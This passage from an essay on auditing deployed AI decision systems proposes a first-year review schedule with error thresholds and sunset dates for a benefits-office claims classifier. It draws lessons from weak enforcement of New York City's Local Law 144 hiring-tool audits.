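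*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides and excessive alerts among the warning signs for laboratory systems. It also recommends a fresh assessment whenever somebody retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how data enter the system. The last change is easy to miss because the person making it may not know the system is affected. At the benefits office, a colleague in another department could redesign the claim form without knowing that the classifier reads it.

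*High Time for Pathology AI* suggests separate warning and stop thresholds, so that a small deterioration leads to an investigation and a dangerous one leads to suspension. Without a warning threshold, staff may hesitate to report a problem because the only response is to switch the system off.

Facchini argues that new audits should follow model changes rather than a fixed schedule. This makes sense when the deployer knows about a change, but vendors may not disclose it. Their promises ranged from no notice to six months' notice, and they missed the promised period in both cases that Facchini could check.

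The benefits office can look for unannounced updates by running the same 200 old claims through the classifier every week. If the classifier normally gives the same answer to the same claim, a different answer means something has changed. A firm with a chatbot would instead have to compare how often the chatbot's answers contained errors from one test to the next.

Incident reports are also an unreliable trigger. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers AI that clears healthy X-rays without a radiologist. It argues that incident reports are likely to miss problems because reporting rates for medical devices are low, and suggests that radiologists also read a random selection of the cleared X-rays. The benefits office needs its monthly sample for the same reason. Triggers let the office react faster, but they can't replace routine checks.

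### A schedule for the first year

Before the first results arrive, the office should name the person who will act on them. This could be the head of claims, with a named deputy, but not the manager who bought the classifier. The decision-maker needs the authority to stop the classifier without asking a committee. The consequences below should apply automatically unless the decision-maker publishes a reason for departing from them.

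| When | Evidence | Written consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each week of month 1 | 75 random claims | If 10 or more are wrong, officers take over the worst-affected types of claim the next day |
| End of month 1 | All 300 claims | 7 or fewer wrong: keep the classifier. 8 to 22: keep it, with officers deciding all refusals. 23 or more: suspend it |
| End of month 3 | 1,000 more claims, and a comparison with officers' unaided decisions | If the whole confidence interval is above the break-even rate, begin a planned switch to officers. If one group has most of the errors, send that group to officers |
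| Each month from month 4 | 300 claims, added to the CUSUM | If the total reaches 10, check 500 more claims within two weeks and narrow the classifier's use if they confirm the rise |
| Months 6 and 9 | Error rates by group, overrides, appeals and costs | Tighten, keep or relax the safeguards, with reasons |
| Month 12 | The full year's results | Use ends unless the decision-maker renews it |

The month 1 thresholds come from the 95% interval and the 5% break-even rate. With 7 errors in 300 claims, the top of the interval is just below 5%, and with 23 errors the bottom is just above 5%. Most results will probably fall between these thresholds, so the office should check more claims in months 2 and 3.

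Over the year, officers would check 4,000 claims, fewer than 1% of the total. The checks would cost $80,000, at $20 each, and take about eight months of one officer's time. The formal reviews become less frequent after month 3, but the office shouldn't stop its monthly sample just because the results are good, since a fault could begin the following month.

A smaller deployer can use the same structure with fewer cases. The firm with the summariser might check 50 summaries in each of the first two months, then 50 every eight months and after each model update.

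### New York City's yearly audits

Scheduled reviews can easily change nothing. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is an example. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 can meet the audit requirement by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

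For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because they may not have used a tool that it covers. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered.

The published audits have serious weaknesses too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit, so they could not have shown whether the tool had changed. At least one audit used randomly generated scores in place of real applicants' scores. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the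 old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit of that enforcement by the New York State Comptroller. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

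In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department didn't routinely check when each employer's last audit took place, so an employer could keep using a tool after its audit expired with little risk that the city would notice. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including monitoring the yearly audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm conducts these audits, so it may benefit from stricter enforcement.

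Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement.

New York's experience supports the objection that reviews turn into rituals, but it is weak evidence against reviewing itself. The city required annual audits but set no passing standard and barely checked whether the audits happened. The benefits office can avoid both mistakes with written thresholds and an outside overseer who checks that reviews happen on schedule. Each review should use claims decided since the last one and record the model's version, so that next year's reviewers can tell what changed.

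The office should also record what each review led it to do. If four reviews in a row lead to no action, the classifier may be working well or the reviewers may be missing its mistakes. The office can find out which by adding invented claims with known errors to the next audit sample.

### Sunset dates

The last row of the schedule is a sunset date, after which the office must stop using the classifier unless somebody renews it. Without one, a busy manager can keep a system running for years by never making a decision. New York's one-year limit works similarly on paper, but the department did not check dates, so little happened when an audit expired. The benefits office could make its date harder to ignore by having the vendor's contract end on the same day.

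The main objection to sunset dates is that a lapse may harm the people who depend on the service. Claimants, for example, would suffer if the office's few remaining officers had to decide every claim. The decision-maker should therefore settle renewal by month 9, which leaves three months to recruit and retrain officers. If nobody decides in time, the classifier could lose its power to refuse claims before it loses its power to approve them. A hospital should restore full routine observations before a deterioration alert lapses.

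An overseer might also allow one extension of up to 60 days, signed by someone outside the project and published with the reasons for it. A second extension would suggest that the office never intended to stop.

If the first year goes well, the next sunset date could be two years away. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that approval should also lapse when the conditions it was based on, such as the model version or safety settings, change materially, but notes that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should count. The office can settle this for itself by naming the approved model version and the types of claim it may decide in the renewal document.
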